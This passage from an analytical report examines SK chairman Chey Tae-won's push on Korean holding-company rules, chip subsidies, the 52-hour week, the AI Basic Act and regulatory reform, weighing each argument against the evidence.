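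The plant company would then lease the finished plant to SK hynix, and the investors would earn their return from the rent. Korean law treats this kind of leasing as a financial business, so the government also had to propose an exception to the separation of finance and industry.

### Chey's request and the answers to it

President Lee raised the subject himself on 1 October 2025, at a meeting with Chey, Samsung's Lee Jae-yong and OpenAI's Sam Altman. He said the government could consider relaxing the separation between finance and industry for AI if there were safeguards against monopoly. The Asia Business Daily's *The Out-of-Place Debate Over Easing the Separation Between Finance and Industry* found it unclear why AI investment needed the change.

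Chey denied in November that he was asking for an end to the separation of industrial and financial capital. He said he wanted some system, whatever its name, that could handle AI investment of this size. The distinction is partly fair, because the words Financial News quotes from his meeting on 19 November are about raising money, and the newspaper says people interpreted them as a call to ease the separation. But the same article lists that rule among those he wanted changed, and SK could not have carried out the leasing plan without an exception to it.

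The Fair Trade Commission, which enforces competition law and the limits on holding companies, was wary of loosening the rules. Its chair, Ju Biung-ghi, agreed in October to review "reasonable improvements", according to The Asia Business Daily. But by 1 December he was warning that looser rules could further concentrate the economy in a few hands (Lee, 2025, *AI investment race tests South Korea's resolve to keep finance and industry apart*).

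Solidarity for Economic Reform, a civic group that campaigns on corporate governance, said SK hynix should use its profits first, then loans, then new shares, and objected that SK wanted the government to let it skip those steps. The group also feared that the National Growth Fund would invest in the plant companies and collect only rent, while SK hynix and Chey took most of the profit from the chips and the public carried too much of the risk.

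That criticism is strong when public money is involved. The fund would receive only its rent even if memory prices soared, and after a collapse it might own half of a building that nobody else could easily use. The criticism is weaker for private investors, who can refuse the terms or ask for higher rent. The Korea Times reported the group's claim that SK had presented the idea to the government as an "SK hynix investment model", which makes it harder to treat the change as a general reform for the chamber's members.

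On 10 December, President Lee said the government was preparing practical measures that would not undermine the separation. The government kept the general principle and offered the 50% rule and the leasing exception only to advanced industries. Neither could take effect until the law changed.

In July 2026, a lawmaker introduced a bill to allow a stake of 50% in jointly funded chip ventures, according to Wang (2026) in *South Korean bill could let SK Hynix bring in outside investors*. Edaily described the plan as covering chip plants outside the capital region. Under that version, SK could use it in the southwest but not at Yongin, although the company had cited Yongin's rising cost to argue for the change. As of 21 July, the government still aimed to change the law in the second half of the year, and the 50% threshold was in dispute, according to Kim Beom-ju (2026) in *Easing Holding-Company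 Rules for Chip Investment*.

That same month the commission also moved to restrict another way of raising outside money, proposing that a holding-company group keep at least 50%, up from 30%, of any subsidiary it newly lists on the stock market, Kim Hyun-gu reported. When a parent and its subsidiary are both listed, the parent's shareholders can lose part of the business they thought they had bought. Ju told legislators in October that the change was necessary even if it made raising money harder, according to Edaily's *Minimum Stake in Listed Subsidiaries to Rise to 50%* (2026). In the same month SK hynix halted the planned listing of Solidigm, its American flash-memory subsidiary, as regulators tightened the rules on such listings (Noh (2026), *Are Overseas Subsidiaries' Listings Blocked?*).

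### The special law and the 52-hour week

The legislature agreed more easily on infrastructure. On 29 January 2026 it passed a special law on semiconductors by 199 votes to none, with seven abstentions. The law creates a presidential committee for the industry and lets the state designate chip clusters, support their electricity, water and roads, and exempt projects from preliminary feasibility studies, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"Semiconductor Special Act" Passes National Assembly Plenary Session*. A special account will pay for support until 2036, according to the same newspaper's *Jinwook Jung's "Special Act on Strengthening and Supporting the Semiconductor Industry"*. The law includes much of what Kwak had asked for in December. Skipping the feasibility study saves time but removes an early check on whether a publicly funded road or pipeline is worth its cost.

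The main dispute was over working hours. Korean law limits most employees to 52 hours a week, including 12 of overtime, and earlier drafts would have exempted chip research staff. KCCI supported an exemption. In a survey it published in March 2025, about three-quarters of companies with research departments said the limit had reduced their research output. Business groups argued that chip designs have to be ready when customers want them, and that engineers sometimes need to work through a problem without stopping.

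Unions replied that long hours damage workers' health and that an exemption for chip researchers would soon spread to other jobs. They pointed out that companies could already get permission for researchers to work up to 64 hours a week for limited periods. Bizhankook's *Will the '52-Hour Workweek Exception' Special Act Really Save the Semiconductor Industry?* questioned whether the exemption would help chipmakers.

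The unions have the better evidence. KCCI's survey measured employers' beliefs, not research output, and SK hynix overtook Samsung in high-bandwidth memory while both companies faced the same limit. The ruling party rejected the exemption, so the law passed without it. Legislators agreed to pursue the question in a separate bill, according to Financial News' *Semiconductor Special Act Finally Passes After Many Twists and Turns* (2026).

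### A possible bubble and aid to a profitable company

Speaking for SK in Ulsan in September 2026, Chey warned of a bubble. AI must "eventually reach a structure where it can sustain investment on its own", he said, according to The Korea Times. His warning is also a reason for caution with public money.

This is compatible with asking for public support, because a state can reasonably help an industry through its expensive early years if it expects the industry to pay its own way later. But the warning means that returns are uncertain for taxpayers as well as for SK. Public money is safer in infrastructure than in plants and data centres, because power lines and water pipes could serve other factories if AI demand fell short. A half-empty data centre with ageing processors would be much harder to reuse.

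Economists also object that aid for profitable companies may pay for investment they would have made anyway. SK hynix made an operating profit of about 47 trillion won in 2025. By the end of June 2026, it held 88 trillion won in cash and similar assets, and its borrowing had fallen, Financial News reported. Those holdings are more than twice the 42 trillion won it plans to invest in Cheongju over four years, according to The Asia Business Daily. The company also chose Yongin in 2019 and built M15X under the old ownership rule. With AI companies short of memory, it has strong reason to keep building.

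SK replies that a good year is a poor guide to the next one. Memory prices rise and fall sharply, and a plant started in a boom may open in a slump. The 88 trillion won would cover only about 15% of the planned spending at Yongin, and a company that waited until it had saved the rest would lose customers to its rivals. SK hynix has also argued that outside partners would leave it financially stronger. Chey could add that the state benefits from the boom too. According to Song Ki-wook, the National Assembly created a fund on 2 December 2026 from the extra tax the chip industry was paying.

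The reply is more convincing for the ownership rule than for the tax credit. Selling half of a plant to willing investors spreads the risk of a slump and need not cost taxpayers anything. A higher credit saves SK hynix the most tax in years when its profits are already large, and the estimated 500 billion won a year is only about 1% of its 2025 operating profit. That amount is unlikely to decide whether a plant goes ahead, though it might influence where a company builds.

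In July 2026 the Korea Corporate Governance Forum, a shareholder rights group, objected that Chey had personally announced SK hynix's 1,100-trillion-won investment plan. The forum said he owns no SK hynix shares and does not sit on its board, but is a director of SK Inc., whose interests may differ from SK hynix's. It wanted SK hynix's board to decide on the investment, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK hynix's 1,100 Trillion Won Investment Should Be Decided by the Board*.

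A public investor such as the National Growth Fund could ask for similar protection. If it bought into an SK plant, it could demand a share of the chip profits as well as rent. Taxpayers would have a better reason to accept losses in a slump if SK hynix gave up some of its gains in a boom.

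## Regulation: the AI Basic Act and his wider plan for reform

Chey wants Korea to rely less on prohibitions and to reward companies for good results. He also wants predictable rules. He has returned to these ideas often since April 2025, but has said almost nothing about the AI Basic Act, Korea's main law on AI.

### What the AI Basic Act requires

The National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act on 26 December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. Korea was the second jurisdiction to adopt a comprehensive AI law, after the European Union, according to the US International Trade Administration's *South Korea Artificial Intelligence (AI) Basic Act*. Much of the Act promotes the industry by supporting research, training data, start-ups and data centres. The main duties on companies take up only six articles, as listed by the Ministry of Science and ICT (2026).

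The heaviest of these duties apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights, in areas such as healthcare, energy, transport and hiring. A company offering such a system must manage its risks, keep it under human supervision, and publish its plans for reducing risks and protecting users, with contact details for whoever is responsible. According to Lee (2026), in *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, the science ministry judges whether a system is high-impact by how widely people use it and how severe and frequent the harm could be.

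Companies that offer generative AI, which produces text, images or sound, must tell users so and label what it makes. Separate safety duties apply to systems that took a total of at least 10²⁶ calculations to train, use the most advanced technology and could gravely threaten basic rights. Their developers must assess and reduce the risks and keep monitoring them, Newsis reported. The 60,000 processors first planned for SK's Ulsan data centre would reach that total in about seven weeks if each did 400 trillion useful calculations a second.

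The largest fine under the AI Basic Act is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Companies can be fined for failing to disclose their use of AI or ignoring an order to correct a problem, but the government has promised a grace period of at least a year, so fines cannot start before January 2027. In the EU, the maximum is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. *EU High-Risk AI Rules Postponed to December 2027* (Song, 2026) cites an estimate that complying with the EU's rules costs €29,300 a year for each high-risk system. If costs in Korea are similar, a company could save money by ignoring the law and paying the fine.

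Legislators have already changed the Act. Since 21 July 2026, public bodies have had to consider AI products first when buying, and the state has had to support people who struggle to use AI, according to Edaily. An amendment passed in October requires government-funded projects to share their AI training data through the public site AI Hub, Newspim reported. Neither change reduced the main duties on companies.

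Companies still find those duties confusing. By September 2026 the ministry's help desk had received 461 online questions about the Act, 212 of them about disclosure and labelling, according to Cho Byeo-ri of the Electronic Times. The ministry is rewriting its guidelines on high-impact AI and hopes to finish in January 2027, but the work may take until the middle of that year, Seoul Shinmun reported. The grace period could therefore end before companies know which of their systems count as high-impact. The government should extend it until the guidelines are out, at least for breaches that depend on whether a system is high-impact.

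### Chey's silence on the Act

Chey does not appear to have taken a public position on the AI Basic Act. He is not reported to have mentioned it in his main speeches on regulation, and there is no clear record of him supporting or opposing its rules on labelling, high-impact AI or computing power. He might want a weaker Act, given his general complaints about regulation, but he could also welcome it as the kind of single, predictable framework he keeps asking for.

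KCCI's position on the AI Basic Act is not much clearer. On 9 September 2026 the chamber gave the National Assembly proposals on AI and other advanced industries, but Ryu Eun-ju's report on the handover does not mention the Act.

The best-known demands for delay came from other groups. The Korea Internet Corporations Association, which represents companies such as Naver and Kakao, published a paper five days after the Act passed, warning that the Act's vague rules could hold back the industry it was meant to promote (Asia Business Daily's *Concerns Over AI Basic Act's Ambiguous Regulations Hindering Industry Development*). At a parliamentary hearing in February 2025, the association's chairman, Park Seong-ho, argued for applying the rules gradually. Asia Business Daily's *Now is the Korean AI Golden Time* gives the proposed grace period as two to three years. One legislator wanted to postpone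 the Act until January 2029, according to Lee.

Critics of the Act often cite a survey in which only two of 101 AI companies (2%) said they were ready for it. Startup Alliance, which supports start-ups and has an interest in lighter rules for them, ran the survey in December 2025. Public consultation on the decree that fills in the Act's details was open until late that month, so companies could hardly have prepared for the final version. The survey measured how ready start-ups felt, so it is weak evidence about the large companies and manufacturers in KCCI. It is good evidence that the government left preparation too late, but not that the Act's duties are too heavy.

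### Too strict, too vague or too weak

Companies complain that parts of the Act are unclear and that some of its requirements are excessive. Both complaints came up at a meeting that Startup Alliance held in January 2026. Jung Jieun, who runs the start-up KODIT, said it was unclear how much AI a piece of content had to involve before it needed a label. She also thought it excessive to hold AI companies responsible when users remove a watermark, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ahead of the World's First AI Framework Act*. A clearer definition of what needs a label would address only the first complaint.

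The same distinction helps in judging the proposals to change the Act. *From Managing High-Risk AI to Easing Labelling* (Ahn, 2026) describes nine amendment bills that legislators introduced between 22 June and 3 August 2026.

| Proposal | Effect on clarity | Effect on companies' duties |
|---|---|---|
| New ministry guidelines on high-impact AI | Clearer | Depends on where the ministry draws the line |
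| Ahn Cheol-soo's bill: developers add labels that machines can read, services add labels that people can see | Clearer | Divides the work between companies |
| Kim Woo-young's bill: no label for simple edits such as colour correction | Clearer | Lighter |
| Kim Hyun's bill: companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do | Adds a new rule | Heavier |
| Jeon Jong-deok's bill: AI that assigns or manages workers counts as high-impact | Clearer | Heavier |

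The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank that receives money from technology companies, makes the fullest case that the duties themselves are badly designed. Its paper *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* calls them blunt and argues that labels are easy to remove and don't stop fraud or disinformation. It also argues that the computing used in training is a poor guide to danger, since a small model can do serious harm in a hospital. ITIF would drop the computing threshold and have the state's AI safety institute test systems once they are in use. For high-impact AI, it would replace much of the paperwork with measurable standards set by the ministry responsible for each sector.

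ITIF is right about small models, but the high-impact rules exist to cover them. The threshold is meant to identify unusually powerful systems before anyone uses them. If such a system could help someone attack a power grid, testing it after release would be too late. Under the government's decree, computing power alone does not trigger the safety duties, which also addresses part of the criticism.

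Civil-society groups and human rights lawyers think the Act protects people too little. Lee gives the example of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, which in January 2026 could turn ordinary photographs of people into sexually explicit ones. The Act would require a label on such an image and allow a fine if the label was missing, but it would do nothing else for the person pictured. A separate law on sexual violence does punish people who make such images to distribute them. Korea's human rights commission also warned that the decree's vague wording would leave loopholes.

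Yang Seung-yeop, writing for the Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs, a state research body, concluded that the Act combines European protection of rights with American promotion of industry but favours industry. The budget does too. For 2027 the science ministry plans to spend more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure and less than 30 billion won on safety and trust (Park, 2026, *AI Safety Budget 224 Times Smaller Than Performance and Infrastructure*).

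The critics have the stronger case on remedies. The Act provides for explanations to "affected persons", such as a patient whose scan an AI system reads, but none of its articles deals with compensation. ITIF and the critics do agree that the Act checks a company's paperwork more than the safety of its system. Testing results would be fairer to careful companies and more useful to the people at risk.

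The government is now trying to stop AI laws from multiplying. On 6 November 2026 the presidential AI council adopted a framework that puts the Basic Act at the centre, Cho reported. By then, members of the current National Assembly had introduced 477 AI-related bills, more than four times the monthly rate under the previous Assembly. Under the framework, ministries should rely on existing laws first and propose new ones only to fill gaps, such as in defence (Seoul Shinmun). This would meet much of the demand for predictability without removing any of the Act's duties.

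### Rewards in place of prohibitions

Chey set out his general approach at the launch of a National Assembly forum on industry on 22 April 2025, saying that governments could no longer solve every social problem alone and should measure what companies contribute and pay them for it (The Korea Times, 2025). On 28 August 2026, he told Prime Minister Han Seong-sook that deregulation alone would fail because social problems will lead to new rules however many the state removes, so the country has to deal with the causes (Shin Ji-hoon).

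This argument is more interesting than the usual call to cut red tape. If AI made care for the elderly much cheaper, for instance, the state might need fewer rules and taxes to provide it. But companies cause some of the problems that rules address. When a company's hiring software rejects qualified women, paying better employers would not help those women. Rewards work best for encouraging companies to do more than the minimum, so the state still needs prohibitions for companies that would do less.

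Chey's main evidence is a programme that SK has run for ten years. It puts a money value on the good that social enterprises do and pays them part of it in cash. On 21 September 2026, he said that some 470 companies had produced social results worth 540 billion won, and that the sales of those that received payments had grown by about 35% (Kwon Seo-a).

The sales figure needs a time period and a comparison. Growth of 35% is impressive over three years, at more than 10% a year, but over ten years it is only 3% a year, and inflation could account for much of that. Companies that join such a programme may also be better run than those that don't, and would have grown faster anyway.

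A fair test would compare them with similar companies that applied and narrowly missed a place. If those companies grew by 25%, the payments could explain only about 10 of the 35 percentage points. The 540 billion won needs the same comparison, since some of the companies would have done the same work without SK's money. SK could settle much of this by publishing the results for rejected applicants. If more companies qualify than SK can pay, choosing among them by lottery would allow an even better comparison.

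Even a good result would not show that rewards can replace rules. Social enterprises exist to solve social problems, so paying them supports work they already want to do. But SK's programme has not tested how a reward would affect a company that profits from an unsafe product.

### Rules that depend on a company's size

Chey's most persistent complaint is that Korean companies lose support and face more rules as they grow. In September 2025, at a forum KCCI had set up with two other business groups, he said that companies approaching 2 trillion won in assets, where many rules begin, would stay at 1.9 trillion. He called this "Peter Pan syndrome", according to Financial News' *Choi Tae-won* (2025). In August 2026 he told the prime minister that benefits should go to companies that grow and should depend on what makes each industry competitive.

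Size thresholds do give companies an incentive to stay small. In France, where extra duties begin at 50 employees, economists have found an unusual number of companies just below that size. A similar cluster of Korean companies just below 2 trillion won would support Chey's claim, and KCCI is well placed to publish the figures.

But the 2-trillion-won line also helps small shareholders keep control of management, because listed companies above it must have an audit committee and fill most of their board seats with outside directors. Phasing in these duties over several years would keep them in place while giving companies less reason to stay small. Chey has not said whether he would accept that. At Seoul National University on 5 November 2026 he again called for incentives to grow, but Jeon Jun-gang noted that the lecture material did not say which rules Chey would change or how the incentives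 would be designed.

In a related criticism, ITIF objects that the AI Basic Act gives small and medium-sized companies priority for support. ITIF wants the state to help companies of every size, so that large ones can pay for expensive research. This is reasonable when only a large company can do the work, but less convincing as a general rule, because a ten-person start-up, unlike SK, usually can't hire lawyers to interpret the Act.

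### Test sites and special zones

Chey gave the prime minister two examples of outdated rules. One company had been unable to invest in new equipment for 40 years because a local government owned land inside its industrial estate. Another estate allowed companies to make rice cakes but not bread, Hwang Se-ung reported. The second case probably arose because industrial estates usually admit companies by industry code, and rice cakes and bread have different codes.

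Both examples are persuasive, partly because it is hard to see whom the restrictions protect. But neither involves AI or needs an experiment, since the local government could sell or lease the land and the estate could add bread to its list. The examples support clearing out old rules, but they offer little reason to relax rules on medical software or self-driving cars.

For harder cases, Chey proposed two or three test sites where the state would relax rules and measure the benefits and side effects. AI would analyse the results and predict what each change would do elsewhere, helping ministers decide which rules to reform first. Korea already has regulatory sandboxes, which let a company try a product under a temporary exemption, and KCCI has helped companies apply for them since 2020. In April 2025, Chey proposed a "mega sandbox" that would cover a whole region and add AI infrastructure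 and generous incentives.

Testing a rule change before applying it nationally is sensible, but the mega sandbox would be a poor experiment. If a region gets lighter rules, new data centres and subsidies in the same year, nobody can tell which of them made its companies grow. AI analysis wouldn't solve this, because three sites are too few to separate the effects of several changes. The state would need to change fewer things at once and compare each site with a similar place where the rules stayed the same.

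Small trials can also miss rare harms. Suppose an AI medical tool seriously injures one patient in 100,000 each year. A trial site with 50,000 patients would have about a 60% chance of seeing no injuries in its first year, which would make the tool look safe. But it would injure about 100 people a year if used on 10 million. An independent body should therefore run the trials and decide beforehand what would end them, and the companies involved should have to compensate anyone they hurt.

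Han agreed that some rules had outlived their purpose. She promised to quickly remove those that ministries could settle themselves and to send disputes between ministries to the government's regulatory reform committee. But she said the government would not relax every rule. Her answer suits Chey's examples, since the industrial-estate problems are the kind ministries could settle quickly themselves, while most AI safety rules are not.

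The government has already loosened some rules for data centres. A special law published on 9 June 2026 lets companies apply for all their permits through the science ministry and sets time limits for decisions. It also exempts centres outside the capital region, up to a certain size, from an assessment of their effect on the power grid (Kang, 2026, *Science Ministry Speeds Up Rules for AI Data Centre Special Law*). The time limits help companies without lowering any standard. The exemption is riskier, because several mid-sized centres can overload a local line as easily as a large one.

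"Mega special zones" could go further. At a forum KCCI held with the government on 2 July 2026, Lee Jeong-hee of Chung-Ang University said the three megaprojects needed zones combining regulatory exemptions with computing, data, skilled workers and public contracts. Lee Jeong-hee's model was Austin, Texas, where economic output roughly tripled in the 20 years after 2002, Lee Dong-hyuk reported. But Austin's population nearly doubled in that time, and one successful city is little evidence of how often such zones fail. Another speaker, Hong Sa-heum, warned that AI might draw still more business to the capital unless the state gave other regions priority.

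### A seat in the National Assembly

On 9 September 2026, Chey and Speaker Cho Jeong-sik launched a joint committee on economic growth, which they co-chair and which gives Chey a regular channel to lawmakers. Cho had suggested a permanent forum when he visited KCCI after becoming speaker, and Chey accepted at the Jeju Forum in July. The heads of three parliamentary committees lead its subcommittees, Park Ji-eun reported. The joint committee can discuss and propose laws but not pass them.

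At the launch, Chey repeated his July plea for predictability, asking legislators to "reduce the variables" at home because companies could not predict what would happen abroad. He also wanted lawmaking to keep pace with business and laws to change constantly, as technology does.

Those two requests are in tension, since a law that changes constantly is hard to predict. A fixed timetable would help. If the science ministry updated its AI guidelines every January and gave companies six months to adapt, the rules could keep up with the technology and companies would know when to expect changes.

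The committee also makes Chey's conflict of interest more direct. Yoo Dong-soo, who heads one of its subcommittees, chairs the parliamentary committee that oversees the Fair Trade Commission and therefore deals with the holding-company rules SK wants changed. Reports of the launch mention no unions, consumer groups or rights organisations among the new committee's leaders. Publishing the proposals and the names of the companies that asked for them would be a modest safeguard.

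### What he says about AI's harms

Chey's comments on the dangers of AI are brief. Asia Business Daily's *Chey Tae-won* (2026) quotes him telling legislators in his April 2026 lecture that "we must guard against the negative effects that AI may bring", but does not record him naming any. In September he called for "human-centred AI", by which he meant that AI could help find the causes of problems such as ageing and climate change, but solving them still took human empathy. This view concerns how to use AI well and does not address how to protect people when AI goes wrong.

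He has been more specific about economic risks, such as a bubble, but does not appear to have spoken publicly about severe ones, such as AI helping terrorists or escaping human control. Those risks were in the news that September, after Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, called for outside safety checks whenever AI reached certain levels of ability. Sam Altman of OpenAI and others agreed on the need to control the pace of AI development.

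Chey can less easily leave that subject to the companies that train AI models now that he wants SK to build models as well as supply memory chips. A large enough model would bring SK under the Act's safety duties. His parliamentary committee may also raise the subject. Kim Sung-won, another of its subcommittee heads, introduced a bill in August that would let the state designate and manage AI models that seriously threaten national security or public safety.
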